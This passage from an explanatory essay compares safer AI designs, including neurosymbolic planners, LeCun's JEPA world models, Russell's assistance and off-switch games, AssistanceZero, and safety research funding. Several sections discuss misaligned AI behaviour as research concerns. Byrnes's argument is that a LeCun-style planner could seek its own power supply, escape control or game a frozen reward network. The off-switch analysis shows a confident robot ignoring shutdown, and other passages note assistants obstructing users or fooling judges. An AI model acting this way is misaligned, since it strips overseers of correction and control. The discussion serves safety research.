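The planner searches for a sequence of allowed moves from the starting position to the goal. For each move, it calls a neural network trained to carry out that kind of move. The network starts with random noise and refines it into commands for the arm.

A program inferred the rules from 50 demonstrations of stacking blocks. People had labelled the high-level steps in these demonstrations, but none showed the puzzle's solution. The planner uses the inferred rules in the same way as any others.

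Duggan and colleagues compared this robot with π0, a vision-language-action model (VLA), a type of neural network that turns images and a written instruction directly into movements. They trained π0 further on 300 demonstrations, half of which were complete solutions with three blocks. They also trained a second version to follow one instruction at a time and gave it a correct plan. All the tests took place in simulation.

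| Task | Neurosymbolic system | π0 alone | π0 with a correct plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move | 99% | 87% | 60% |
| Three blocks | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Four blocks | 78% | 0% | 0% |

Training the neurosymbolic system took 34 minutes, while fine-tuning either version of π0 took more than a day and a half. The training used about 1 percent as much energy as the fine-tuning.

Much of the difference came from how well the robots handled blocks, rather than from the rules. If each move succeeds 87 percent of the time, seven moves in a row succeed about 38 percent of the time (0.87⁷), close to π0's 34 percent. The same rough calculation gives 93 percent for the neurosymbolic system. Duggan and colleagues also attribute most of π0's failures to clumsy movements rather than moves in the wrong order, and π0 did worse with a correct plan than without one.

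The four-block puzzle is better evidence for Marcus. Neither system had practised it. π0 tended to repeat the moves for three blocks, while the neurosymbolic system only had to search for a longer plan. A large language model can sometimes supply the plan too. GPT-5, released in 2025, produced the best possible plan in 84 percent of attempts and an invalid one in the rest. The symbolic planner's rules exclude illegal moves.

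A later experiment in *Vector-Quantized World Model* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) complicates the argument. In it, a real robot arm solved the four-disk Tower of Hanoi. The system turns camera images into a limited set of codes, grouping images by how many steps the controller needs to get from one to another, then searches for a path through the codes. After training only on short sequences of moves, it completed 100 percent of the task on average, compared with 3 percent for π0.5, a newer relative of π0.

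This system plans over separate states, as the Tufts planner does, but its codes have no names or readable rules. Explicit planning may therefore account for much of the reliability that Marcus attributes to symbols, and a planner can have that reliability even if nobody can read its codes.

Neurosymbolic systems have also done well outside puzzles. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) combines a vision model with symbolic search and reports success rates of 90 to 99.5 percent in two simulators of household tasks. Small models that could search over an explicit list of actions and their effects were more reliable than much larger models without such a list. *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation* (Chavan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tries a similar approach for handling surgical instruments, a task in which a robot has to remember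 which steps it has finished.

### Learned logic programs

Inductive logic programming (ILP) goes further than these hybrids, because everything it learns is a set of logical rules. People supply facts, examples and some background knowledge, and the program searches for rules that explain the examples. From a few families, it might learn

grandparent(X, Z) if parent(X, Y) and parent(Y, Z)

A comparison with neural networks, one property at a time, mostly favours ILP where the data are already in symbols:

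| Property | Learned logic program | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a requirement | People can write it into the background rules | Training can usually only penalise violations |
| Changes to the data | Renaming things rarely matters, but reversing one example can change every rule | Small random changes rarely matter, but an attacker's small changes can |
| Control over learning | People limit the vocabulary, form and length of the rules | People choose the architecture but poorly understand which solutions training prefers |
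| Verification | Often easy for simple kinds of logic | Very hard beyond small networks |
| Editing | People add or delete a rule | More training may change other behaviour |
| Readability | People can read each rule | People need interpretability tools |

These advantages have limits. Verifying logic programs can be extremely slow in the worst case too, and some ILP systems that tolerate errors in their data may not satisfy every requirement. In one small study, 16 people used learned logic programs to apply concepts they could not work out from examples, but complicated programs were harder to use.

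The larger problem is that ILP performs far worse than neural networks on almost every task, and deep learning has taken over fields such as chemistry where ILP once did well. ILP also needs neat symbolic data, and most information about the world does not come in that form. A neural network could turn photographs into symbols for ILP, but nobody could read or verify that step, so the hybrid would lose much of what makes ILP attractive.

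ILP may be more useful for writing specifications. People who cannot define safe behaviour can often give examples of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. ILP could suggest a rule that fits the examples, which people could read and correct before using it to check another system. The rule could still be wrong about cases the examples did not cover. Human values would be especially difficult to specify, because people disagree about them and they depend on context.

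### What a symbol's name is worth

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks people greatly overestimate how readable such systems are. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, he considers a small model in which rain or a sprinkler makes a pavement wet, and the wet pavement is slippery. The model looks clear because its variables have names like "rain" and "sprinkler", but the calculation doesn't use those names. Replacing them with random strings would leave the model's answers unchanged, but readers would no longer know what it was about.

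Wentworth argues that interpretability is mainly about how something inside a model corresponds to something in the world. A variable labelled "tree" might respond to anything green, and checking whether it tracks trees is the same problem as checking what a neuron tracks. He suggests it is lucky that deep learning is winning, because unlabelled neurons at least do not give people a false sense of understanding.

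The objection applies fully to large computer-generated models. Nobody would have time to name a billion variables, and automatic names could be wrong, as with Steerling-8B's "sports" concept, which also encodes gender. The codes in Xu and colleagues' robot are already unnamed symbols.

It applies less to AXIOM. The designers fixed the formulas that connect an object's position and colour to the pixels, so the number called "position" has to describe where the object is. AXIOM's object types and laws of motion have no such fixed meaning, but people can work out what they are by watching the game. The Tufts robot is somewhere in between. Its planner treats "red is on blue" as true whenever the vision system reports it. If the vision system mistakes a small block for a large one, the planner will make an illegal move even though it follows its rules correctly.

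Several people who replied to Wentworth thought his title was too strong. One pointed out that a probabilistic model might solve the same problem with far fewer parts. A model with 5 unlabelled parameters is easier to understand than one with 5,000, but cutting a quadrillion parameters to a trillion would still leave a model nobody can read. This is consistent with Wentworth's view of very capable AI, but smaller systems may be much more readable.

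Another reply was that it would be great progress to discover that a neural network was doing Bayesian inference on some enormous model, even if researchers couldn't interpret the model. With a system designed to do Bayesian inference, they know this from the start, and there is less room for other, possibly dangerous computations. This seems right, but knowing that a system does Bayesian inference is not enough to find a dangerous belief among billions of variables.

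A researcher in probabilistic programming cited symbolic models that are large, useful and still readable, including the Unity game engine and the GLEAMviz epidemic simulator. No single person understands every part of such a model, but people can look up what each part does. However, people wrote these programs and organised them for other people to read. Learning does not by itself keep a model tidy, and nobody has shown that a learning system could produce a readable model of everything a frontier model has learned.

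### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known argument against building knowledge into AI in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". Researchers working on chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision repeatedly put human knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more computing power later outperformed those programs. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving as computing gets cheaper.

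AXIOM's results fit the first part of this pattern. Its assumptions about objects gave it an early lead. Its average rose in nine of the ten games when the researchers also set the distance at which objects interact, but they had to tune that distance for each game. With enough practice, the neural networks improved without such help. How AXIOM would perform in a world without neat coloured shapes, where its assumptions might hinder it, matters more than whether the networks would overtake it in every game.

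The bitter lesson is a weaker objection to the hybrids. Sutton criticized building in human knowledge by hand, so his criticism might not apply to a system that learns its own symbols. The Tufts system learned its rules from demonstrations, and a symbolic planner is a form of search, which Sutton recommends. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof also combined a network with exact logical rules, and it improved with training.

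*Tycho* (2026) applies this approach to ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games on a grid. A language model writes a program that predicts how a game will respond to each action, and revises it when the predictions are wrong. Another agent uses the findings to play. People can read the program and test its predictions. But as with verified software, they can't read the language model that writes the program, and the agent that plays could have goals that don't appear in the program.

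### Efficiency is not safety

Most of the evidence for AXIOM and neurosymbolic systems concerns their scores and how much data and energy they use. Using less data and energy may help a safer design get adopted, but cutting a robot's training energy by 99 percent does not make it less likely to hit the person beside it.

Explicit rules can offer more direct protection. A condition added to the Tufts robot's rule for moving a block could prevent the planner from starting a move while somebody's hand is nearby. Engineers could then prove that every plan satisfies the condition in the planner's description of the scene. The proof would not protect a hand that the vision system missed. The rule also controls only which movement the planner selects. A neural network then steers the arm, and it might not stop if a hand appeared.

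AXIOM has no such gap between a readable plan and an unreadable controller. Its objective is a short formula, and its training does not reward it for imitating people or pleasing a rater, the sources of unwanted goals that worry Bengio. This is a plausible safety advantage, but simple games give a system little opportunity to do harm, so they cannot show how much safer this makes AXIOM. A participant in the forum discussion *Why are neuro-symbolic systems not considered when it comes to AI Safety?* said that nobody knows of a neurosymbolic design meaningfully safer than deep learning, but also that alignment researchers had made a big mistake by putting so little work into finding one.

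DARPA has made safety an explicit aim of its Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning programme (ANSR). In its call for proposals, DARPA (2022) argued for hybrids on the grounds that learned systems are hard to understand and easily disturbed, while symbolic systems can come with assurances but cope badly with real-world uncertainty. SRI, a participant, writes in *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* that the programme's systems have to withstand adversarial changes. DARPA selected its teams in 2023. These documents set out requirements and are not evidence that any system has met them.

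A fair test would give a neurosymbolic robot and an end-to-end robot the same rule, such as never moving a block past a hand. The robots would need to be about equally good at handling blocks, unlike those in the Tufts comparison. Researchers could then partly hide the hand, or have an attacker alter the images, and count how often each robot broke the rule.

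## Agents that plan toward an explicit objective, as LeCun and Russell propose

Engineers can also put a rule such as "keep away from hands" into an agent's objective, the formula that ranks its possible plans. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, wants engineers to write that formula and prevent training from changing it. Stuart Russell, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, doubts that people can write down what they want well enough, so he would have the machine treat the goal as unknown and learn about it from people. Under both proposals, people could inspect the part of the design that represents the goal, whereas an ordinary model's goals are somewhere in its trained weights.

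LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs, a company that builds world models. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he considers large language models a dead end.

### Searching for the cheapest plan

LeCun calls his design objective-driven AI and set out most of it in a 2022 position paper, "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence". The design's world model is a neural network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. A cost module gives each predicted state a numerical cost, where lower is better. The system simulates many sequences of actions, as AXIOM does, and looks for the one with the lowest cost. It carries out the first part of that sequence, observes the result and plans again.

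With guardrails, the problem is to choose actions a₁, …, a_T that

minimise C(s_T), subject to G(s_t) ≤ 0 at every step t

where s_t is the predicted state after t actions, C is the cost of the task, and G is a guardrail cost that is positive in any forbidden state.

Suppose a warehouse robot has to carry a box to a shelf and stay at least 1 metre from people. With invented numbers, it might compare three routes:

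| Route | Time | Closest distance to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Straight across | 8 seconds | 0.4 m |
| Around a pillar | 12 seconds | 1.5 m |
| Along the wall | 20 seconds | 3.0 m |

The robot goes around the pillar because that is the fastest route that keeps the required distance. If the engineers had made the guardrail a 3-second penalty instead of a strict limit, the direct route would have had the lowest total, 11 seconds, and the robot would have taken it. The cost module in LeCun's paper likewise combines everything into a single number, so a big enough gain on the task could outweigh a danger.

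LeCun claims that such systems are controllable by construction, because they can only carry out plans that satisfy their guardrails. A language model's refusals are learned behaviors that an unusual prompt may get around. An objective-driven system would check every plan against its guardrails at run time, and engineers could change the guardrails without retraining the world model. AMI Labs wants to work in fields where controllability and safety matter, such as industrial control, robotics and healthcare, according to a company statement that Conffab reposted.

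A correct search with strict limits never selects a plan that the cost module scores as forbidden. But that score depends on the world model's prediction of where people will walk, and on whether the cost module recognises them as people.

### Predicting features instead of pixels

A world model that predicted the next frame of a video pixel by pixel would use much of its capacity on details nobody can predict, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder network turns the video into a list of numbers called features, and a predictor network estimates the features of parts that are hidden or have not happened yet.

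Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained such a model at Meta, with LeCun among the authors. In simplified form, training minimises

loss = |P(E(x)) − E′(y)|

where x is a video with patches missing, y is the complete video, E is the encoder, P is the predictor and E′ is a copy of the encoder that changes more slowly. The loss falls if the features describe a ball's path and leave out the leaves. It would also fall to zero if the encoder produced the same features for every video, which would be useless. The slow copy, which the training program does not adjust directly, helps to prevent this.

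V-JEPA 2's features are harder to interpret than pixels. The model describes each frame of a robot video with about 360,000 numbers, none of which has a name. Engineers can read the formula for the objective, but they can't interpret the numbers that go into it. To make the robot keep its distance from people, they would probably need another trained network to find the people in those numbers.

### Robot arms in two laboratories

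V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of internet video. Assran and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot arm video and records of the arm's movements. The recordings had no rewards or task labels. The team tested the resulting model on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data.

The researchers specified each goal with a photograph of the desired result. For every movement, the system sampled 800 candidates, kept the best, sampled more around them and repeated this ten times. The cost was the difference between the predicted features and those of the photograph. For comparison, they also tested Octo, a network that turns images directly into movements. Octo had learned from more than a million demonstrations, and the team trained it further on the same collection of robot videos. Each success rate below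 comes from 20 trials:

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

These are good results for so little robot data. However, the researchers provided two extra photographs of intermediate steps for the pick-and-place tasks, so they did some of the planning themselves. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

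The team also planned with Cosmos, a model that generates video. Choosing each movement took 4 minutes, compared with 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2, and none of the attempts to place the cup or the box succeeded. The two models differ in more than what they predict, but the comparison shows why LeCun wants a compact representation for planning. Even at 16 seconds per movement, the 18 movements in a pick-and-place task take almost five minutes.

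None of these plans had to satisfy a safety guardrail. The cost function had only one term, the distance to the goal photograph. The researchers limited each movement to about 13 centimetres, but because the training data contained few larger movements. The experiments therefore support LeCun's claim that a robot can plan with a learned world model, but they do not test his claim about control.

### Longer plans at AMI Labs

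Long plans are difficult because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. AMI Labs' newest approach, developed with LeCun and university researchers, is a stack of world models described in *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026). The top level plans in large steps toward the goal. The first state it predicts becomes the goal for the level below, and the lowest level chooses the movements.

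In a simulated maze, a four-legged robot reached its goal 18 percent of the time with one planning level, 39 percent with two, 73 percent with three and 63 percent with four. Planning with three levels also took less computing than planning with one. In a block-pushing task, three levels did worse than two, probably because the training recordings were too short. The search is still substantial, since each level starts with 25 to 800 action sequences and improves them over 30 to 90 rounds, according to a later paper, *WARP-JEPA* (2026).

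The team also used videos of real robots, but only to compare planned arm movements with those of a human operator. They have not yet tried the method on a physical robot. Their first attempt with these videos failed completely because the background was easier to predict than the arm, so the encoder kept the background and discarded the robot. They solved this by also training the model to infer the action taken between two successive states.

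This failure suggests a problem for guardrails, because the most predictable parts of a scene may not be the ones that matter for safety. In another simulation, a second object moved around and occasionally jumped to a random place. The higher levels kept the agent's position but lost much of the information about the second object. A child running through a warehouse is also hard to predict far ahead. Guardrails that checked only the top-level plan might miss her, so engineers would need to apply them at the lower levels too.

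JEPA models also predict an average of the possible outcomes, according to Head Topics' *Counterfactual World Models Enable Zero-Shot Physics Inference for Robots*, a report on a paper by Randall Balestriero, Kerda Varaku and LeCun. Suppose a person in an aisle is equally likely to step a metre left or right. The average position is the middle, so a robot might plan to pass on the left, where she will be half the time.

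The paper proposes a partial remedy. If a boat steers left across a river and lands 2 metres further downstream than the model predicted, the system attributes the difference to a hidden current and adds 2 metres to its prediction for steering right. This correction works for a current that is already flowing, but it could not predict which way a person is about to step.

LeWorldModel, which serves as the lowest level of H-JEPA, has only 15 million weights. According to French Tech Journal's *V-JEPA 2.1*, LeWorldModel plans up to 48 times as fast as systems built on large pretrained models, but does less well in visually complex 3D environments.

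Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues at Meta (*RoboJEPA*, 2026) trained world models with 22 million to 8 billion weights on data from 12 kinds of robot. Prediction errors fell at a predictable rate with more computing, and larger models succeeded more often on a real robot arm. Models with at least 2 billion weights kept the gripper closed after picking up an object, while smaller ones often dropped the object. This is encouraging for LeCun's design, since better predictions should also make guardrails more reliable. However, moving objects to match a photograph is still far from what a general-purpose assistant would have to do.

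### What the cost module would reward

Engineers can write a robot arm's costs in metres and newtons, but LeCun's position paper proposes a broader objective. Its permanent "intrinsic cost" works like pain, hunger and other basic drives in animals, and a trained critic predicts future intrinsic costs. The intrinsic cost might rise when the battery is low and fall when the robot satisfies its curiosity or sees joy in nearby people. LeCun wants to prevent both training and outsiders from changing it, so that the AI cannot drift toward bad behaviour.

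The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that an AI built this way could try to escape human control. For example, a robot whose cost rises when its battery is low has a reason to secure its own power supply if it predicts that people may not recharge it. Removing hunger, pain and curiosity from the cost would not be enough, because even a goal such as designing a better solar cell creates similar incentives.

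Byrnes also doubts that the kinder drives would work, because nobody knows how to write "joy in nearby people" as a formula. He guesses that engineers would ask people to rate video frames, train a network on the ratings, and freeze it. An AI could score highly on that network by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin, so that they kept thanking it. It might also find a strange visual texture that the network wrongly rates as happiness.

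As with errors in a world model, a search through many plans makes such mistakes more dangerous. Suppose the frozen network wrongly approves one bad plan in 10,000, independently each time, and the planner considers 8,000 bad plans, as many as the candidates V-JEPA 2 tried for each movement. The chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.9999^8000 ≈ 0.55

or 55 percent. If that plan also looks cheapest, the planner will choose it. The trained critic has a similar weakness, because a capable AI could invent plans unlike anything in the critic's experience.

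LeCun has argued more generally that intelligence does not by itself create a drive to dominate. This does not answer Byrnes, whose argument needs only a goal and a capable planner. A forum post, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, replies to Byrnes more directly. ("H-JEPA" here means LeCun's original sketch, not AMI Labs' new system.) The post concedes that the design is not provably safe and that the part meant to keep it altruistic could fail, but points out that the same is true of training on human feedback and nearly every other practical approach. It suggests that people and the AI should keep bringing their models of the world into agreement.

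That is a reasonable argument for studying the architecture, but weak support for the claim that it is controllable by construction. Byrnes's objection matters little for a robot arm that moves cups, because the arm has few options and engineers can measure the harms. It is much more serious for an AI that can invent technology or influence people. Byrnes accepts that LeCun's design might lead to controllable AI if researchers worked out what to put in the cost module, but he wants them to do that before they build the rest.

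### A machine that is unsure what people want

If nobody can change the cost, nobody can correct a mistake in it. Russell's proposal starts from the expectation that any objective people write down will contain mistakes. He and his colleagues describe the relationship between a person and a machine as an assistance game, in which both players try to maximise

expected value of Σ γᵗ R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; θ)

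Here s_t is the situation at time t, a_t^H and a_t^R are the actions of the person and the machine, and R is the reward they share. The factor γ can make later rewards count for less. The symbol θ represents what the person wants, which only the person knows at the start. The machine starts with a range of possibilities for θ and narrows it by watching what the person does. If she moves a vase away from the edge of a table, for example, she probably does not want it broken.

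This removes the incentive to deceive raters, which Bengio worries about. The machine's reward depends on θ, so the machine gains nothing by making a person believe that a job went well.

Russell and his colleagues also used this approach to study whether a robot would let people switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. Suppose the robot thinks an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth

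0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

Switching off is worth 0. A person who knows the action's true value will allow it if it is good and switch the robot off if it is bad, so deferring to her is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone, even if its only aim is to help and it has no separate rule about obedience. The reason comes from its uncertainty, since the person's decision gives it information it lacks.

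Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision at rate e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.4 × (−20) × e = 6 − 14e

If the person is wrong 10 percent of the time, the expected value of deferring to her is 4.6. Deferring remains better than switching off until she is wrong about 43 percent of the time. Above that rate, the robot does best to switch itself off without asking.

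*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) criticised the original paper's assumptions about the robot's beliefs and human error as unrealistic, and extended the result to any beliefs and any pattern of error. It showed that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

### When the doubt runs out

The usual objection is that the robot will defer less as it learns more. Keep the payoffs the same and suppose the person is wrong 5 percent of the time:

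| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2.0 | 5.3 |
| 90% | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.4 |

When the robot is 99 percent sure that an action is good, it expects to do better by ignoring the person, because she is more likely to block a good action than to catch a bad one. If its estimate is accurate, this is best for her on average. But the robot may have misread her behaviour. If a well-informed estimate would still be 60 percent, the expected result of acting is −2, compared with 5.3 for deferring to her. The robot therefore has the least reason to let her switch it off when it is confidently wrong, which is when people most need an off switch.

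Russell proposes keeping the machine uncertain about people's preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues want researchers to design agents this way. They argue that people can communicate only some of what they want, so it is reasonable to suppose that a robot still has some doubt.

The table shows that a little doubt may not be enough to make a robot defer. With these payoffs, a robot that is 99 percent sure defers only if the person is wrong less than about 2 percent of the time. Engineers could start the robot with a very broad range of possible preferences so that it rarely becomes that sure, but the range would have to include the true ones. They could also require permission for every serious action, whatever the robot believes. That might be sensible, but the safety would then come from the rule rather than the robot's uncertainty.

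### Building houses with AssistanceZero

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in tiny worlds with a handful of possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which Russell co-authored, tests a much larger world based on the video game Minecraft. A person builds a house from a plan that the assistant cannot see. The building area is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and there are more than 10^400 possible goals. Both players gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose a point for each incorrect one.

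The researchers first trained an assistant with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. It built almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost it points. Rewarding it only for its own actions helped a little. But the researchers warn that this small change to the objective could be dangerous, because it gives the assistant a reason to obstruct the person. The assistant might prevent the person from placing blocks in order to place them itself.

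AssistanceZero separates learning the goal from choosing what to do. Its neural network predicts which blocks belong in the house and what the person will do next. A search program then uses those predictions to compare possible moves, much as Google DeepMind's AlphaZero does in chess. In tests with a simulated person, AssistanceZero built 27 percent of the house, compared with 7 percent for the best PPO assistant.

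The team then compared it with imitations of the standard recipe. One network learned to predict a builder's actions, as a language model predicts text. The researchers trained a second version further to copy an expert human assistant. With a more realistic simulated person, the results were:

| Assistant | Actions by the simulated person | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
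| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder's actions | 240 | 2% |
| Also copies an expert assistant | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

The copying assistant learned from only about nine recorded sessions with an expert, so more data might have helped it. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test training on human ratings, partly because single moves in such a game are hard to rate.

Sixteen people tested the assistants. After a practice round, each person built the same house alone, with the copying assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in varying orders. On average, they rated the copying assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. They were also impressed that it learned from corrections. For example, if it had built the walls too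 high and someone removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

The study also shows why the model of people matters. Simulated people who pursued the goal almost perfectly finished about 96 percent of a house in five minutes, compared with 42 percent for real people. Assistants trained with them performed worst. Simulated people who only imitated recordings were too slow and finished less than 20 percent. The best simulation combined imitation with planning and finished 44 percent. This combination is a practical response to the worry about wrong models of people, but it relied on recordings of people doing one narrow task. The game also had no off switch, so the study did not test whether deference would last.

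Laidlaw and colleagues want to train language models in the same way. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions when the task was unclear, and it would gain nothing by fooling the simulated user. It might still gain by fooling the judge, which would be another unreadable network.

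Once trained, AssistanceZero performed just as well with the search turned off and the network choosing each move directly. This makes the assistant faster, but its behaviour is then encoded in the weights again, and people can read only the objective that shaped it. Developers of LeCun's planners may be tempted to do the same for speed. Assran and colleagues suggest shortening the 16 seconds that V-JEPA 2 needs for each movement by training a network to propose the initial plan.

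## The case for moving research money, and the case against

No alternative to current deep learning is close to replacing a frontier model, and researchers have tried most of them only on small systems or simple tasks. Supporters want governments, donors and companies to pay for larger tests. Opponents would rather spend the money on repairing the models people already use.

### Who pays now

LawZero started in June 2025 with nearly $30 million. Its donors included Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, as well as Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI*. SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025) reported that Bengio expected the money to last about 18 months. That August, the Gates Foundation added a grant of undisclosed size for new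 benchmarks and algorithms. *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025) reported a new total of more than $35 million.

Governments then offered far more. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* gives Canada's share as C$150 million and Germany's as €100 million (a little over C$160 million). The money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and a dedicated computing centre in Canada.

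AMI Labs, LeCun's company, has raised the most. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reported in March that the company had received $1.03 billion when it was less than three months old. Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* lists NVIDIA, Toyota Ventures and two state-owned funds, Singapore's Temasek and France's Bpifrance, among the investors.

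The US National Science Foundation (NSF) ran a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems with two private funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. *Science of Safe AI*, which came out of a workshop for the programme's researchers, says most of them had backgrounds in formal methods or in control theory, robotics and similar fields.

| Funder | Recipient | Commitment | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
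| UK government | ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £59 million | 2024–2027 | ARIA |
| Private donors | LawZero | Nearly $30 million | June 2025 | Campus Technology |
| Gates Foundation | LawZero | Undisclosed; total then above $35 million | August 2025 | Hemmadi |
| Canada and Germany | LawZero | Up to C$300 million | September 2026 | LawZero |
| Private and state-owned investors | AMI Labs | $1.03 billion | March 2026 | Bloomberg |
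| DARPA | Teams in its neurosymbolic programme, ANSR | Research contracts | Teams chosen in 2023 | SRI |
| NSF and two private funders | University researchers | Research grants | Calls in 2023 and 2024 | *Science of Safe AI* |

AMI's investors gave more than 30 times as much as LawZero's first donors, but they were not mainly paying for safety. LeCun tells them that models which predict the next word or pixel will not become broadly capable agents by themselves. He wants to sell to carmakers, aerospace companies and drug companies, and CNA's *Ex-Meta AI chief Yann LeCun's AMI raises $1.03 billion* quotes him as hoping to become "the main provider of intelligent systems". AMI's chief executive has said that the company is starting with fundamental research and will not have a product in three months. Investors will evidently wait for an unusual design if they think it might outperform the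 standard one.

The governments that support LawZero have mixed motives too. The Canadian and German ministers both spoke of sovereignty, meaning that their countries should not depend on foreign AI. Germany's minister also described Scientist AI as though it already worked purely from facts and pursued no goals of its own, but LawZero has yet to publish results from a trained Predictor.

LawZero says it is a non-profit so that neither markets nor governments can pressure it, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. If the full C$300 million arrives, two governments will have provided most of its money. They may be patient, but a minister who has promised a national alternative to American models might want a product before the safety case is ready.

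### Comparing research with data centres

Supporters often compare these sums with what technology companies spend on AI. In late October 2026, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capital investment that year. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) lists $220 billion for Amazon, $195 billion to $205 billion for Google, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135 billion to $145 billion for Meta. In January, the four companies had forecast a total of about $640 billion.

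That is about $2 billion a day. At 70 US cents to the Canadian dollar, the most that LawZero could receive from Canada and Germany equals two and a half hours of it, and AMI's whole funding round equals half a day. Microsoft had just lowered its forecast by $5 billion, more than three times the total of all the sums in the table, because other companies were late in delivering computing capacity.

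However, research grants mostly pay for people. Capital spending pays for buildings, chips, electrical equipment, cooling and networks, according to the Turkish report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. This infrastructure also serves Amazon's cloud customers and Meta's social networks, and much of the equipment will last for years. The capital figures leave out the salaries of the companies' own researchers, including those who work on safety, and some of the data centres could one day train a safer design.

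It would be better to compare what a company spends on making its models more capable with what it spends on making them safe. The comparison would then have to separate research on new designs from research on ordinary models. Neither can be worked out from the roughly $725 billion that the companies plan to invest.

The four companies' spending shows how committed they are to the current approach. In the first nine months of 2026, they spent $496.7 billion on property and equipment, while their operations brought in $498 billion in cash. A company that has put nearly all its operating cash into equipment will want designs that run well on it. That counts against weight-sparse transformers, which use today's AI chips very inefficiently.

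### Proposals for more

In a 2024 paper in *Science*, "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers asked large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. The proposal applies only to research budgets, so it would not mean spending a third of $725 billion. It also covers much more than new designs, so a company could meet the target by testing and monitoring ordinary models.

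The Singapore Consensus, which researchers from several countries drew up in 2025, lists research priorities but sets no budget. It groups the work into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems once they are in use. Inherently safer designs belong mainly in the second group, where they compete for money with better ways of training ordinary models.

*Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, from the American think tank New Lines Institute, calls for the US government to coordinate $1.5 billion of investment over five years in neurosymbolic AI for safety-critical uses, where a failure could injure people or damage the environment. It also calls for the NSF to spend $80 million to $100 million over the same period on an institute for one application of neurosymbolic AI. A separate group at the federal standards agency would work out how to evaluate such systems.

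New Lines gives an economic reason to move the money. It argues that ordinary machine learning has had only modest effects on society and the economy, partly because companies cannot rely on it where failures do harm. The four companies' investment plans suggest they expect much larger effects. But the argument is a good one for aircraft, power plants and surgery, where a low average error rate is not enough.

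The evaluation group may be the most useful part of the plan. It would be risky to spend $1.5 billion on one family of designs before anyone has shown that it is safer. Safety tests could come first, and other designs could compete in them.

Canada shows how much one government's support can grow. In July 2025, it joined a British project on AI alignment, the effort to make AI act as people intend (Government of Canada, 2025). It pledged $1 million to the project (BetaKit, *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*). Fourteen months later, the same government promised LawZero 150 times as much.

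It is harder to know how quickly researchers could use such sums. LawZero had 15 staff at its launch and a budget of $20 million a year ($30 million over 18 months). New Lines' plan would provide $300 million a year, enough for 15 organisations of that size, but there may not be 15 equally good teams. LawZero can use more money because it needs expensive computing, but that also makes mistakes in its next experiments more expensive.

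### Why companies may underpay for safety

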